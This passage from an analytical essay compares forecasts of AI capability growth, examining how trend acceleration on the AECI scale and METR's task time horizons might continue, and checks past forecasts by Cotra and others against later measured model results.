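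These readings differ much more in their forecasts than in their fit. dprkay estimates the new trend at 29 AECI points a year. Given a 1.9-fold acceleration, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year. The table extends each reading for two years. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the related ECI scale.

| What changed after October 2025 | Points gained over the next two years |
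|---|---|
| One jump, then the old slope | 31 |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 50 |
| A single change to the new slope | 58 |
| A slope that rises by another 14 points a year, every year | 100 |
| A slope that grows 1.9-fold every year | 160 |

Which row is right depends on what caused the speedup. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the industry frontier's speedup after 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as the original trend, as it would be if it had sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that the later break came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. If so, the new slope should hold, as in the middle row. Anthropic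 released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a reasoning mode, in February 2025, so this explanation holds only if Anthropic began the large-scale version of that training months later.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why that would point to the lower rows of the table. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace with no extra compute requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both experiments and labor, and if the two matter about equally, the effective labor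 of researchers must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra guesses about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. If better AI raises researchers' effective labor again next year, the pace will rise again too.

Cotra did not see the unredacted report, and the tenfold figure assumes a simple production formula. Anthropic redacted the strongest evidence on the cause, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's word when choosing between the rows. The public data cover about a year after the proposed break. More AECI scores would help distinguish a constant slope from a rising one, but only after the forecasts in the table had begun to diverge.

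### The record of past forecasts

Recent frontier models have been well above METR's original trend. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that trend in March 2025 and expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), an economics paper on whether companies will build software instead of buying it, fitted the trend to frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with eight later ones. All eight were above the line, and the median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, that puts the median model about a year ahead of the trend.

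If the line were right, eight independent misses in the same direction would have a probability of 1 in 256. These eight are weaker evidence against the line, because an error in its slope or starting level affects every later prediction in the same way. They still show that a single exponential fitted to the long record predicted the following year poorly.

Fitting recent data would have helped, by an amount that depends on the starting model. METR's January 2026 doubling times and its horizons for two models from 2025 give the following predictions for a model released in mid-April 2026. Malo and colleagues report METR's highest estimate for a model from that month as 17.4 hours, slightly beyond the range METR considers reliable.

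| Doubling time | Starting from o3 (April 2025) | Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (data from 2019) | 7.3 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 131 days (data from 2023) | 13.9 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 89 days (data from 2024) | 34.6 hours | 14.5 hours |

The slowest rate, the long-run trend, gave less than half the measured horizon from either starting point. The fastest rate gave twice the measured horizon when started from o3 and came within 20% of it when started from Opus 4.5. Error bars usually extend a factor of two either way, so only the overshoot and the long-run trend's shortfalls stand out, and even those are single comparisons.

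Malo and colleagues fit the same equation to data starting in 2019 and to data starting in 2023, and their forecasts differ by about a year. The line from 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches a 40-hour working week around December 2026 and a working month in September 2027. The line from 2019 reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. Faisal reports that models could finish about a week's worth of work by November 2026, which agrees with the faster line and is a year ahead of the slower one. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the agreement is only approximate.

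Cotra's January 2026 forecast also looked too low within weeks. Its median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year was already above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 then solved at least once 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite, all of which take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed instead that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on the same kinds of task.

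The January forecast now looks better than the March correction. If the November results are correctly read as a working week, the record was about 40 hours with a month left in the year, which is the 80th percentile of the original forecast. At Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months, the record would reach around 50 hours by the end of the year, about half the revised guess. The correction relied on one month of surprising results and moved the forecast further than the following nine months supported, which is the usual risk of extrapolating from the newest point.

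Cotra also predicted in March that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. That forecast did well, since Kinniment and colleagues relied largely on estimated human times for their November suite.
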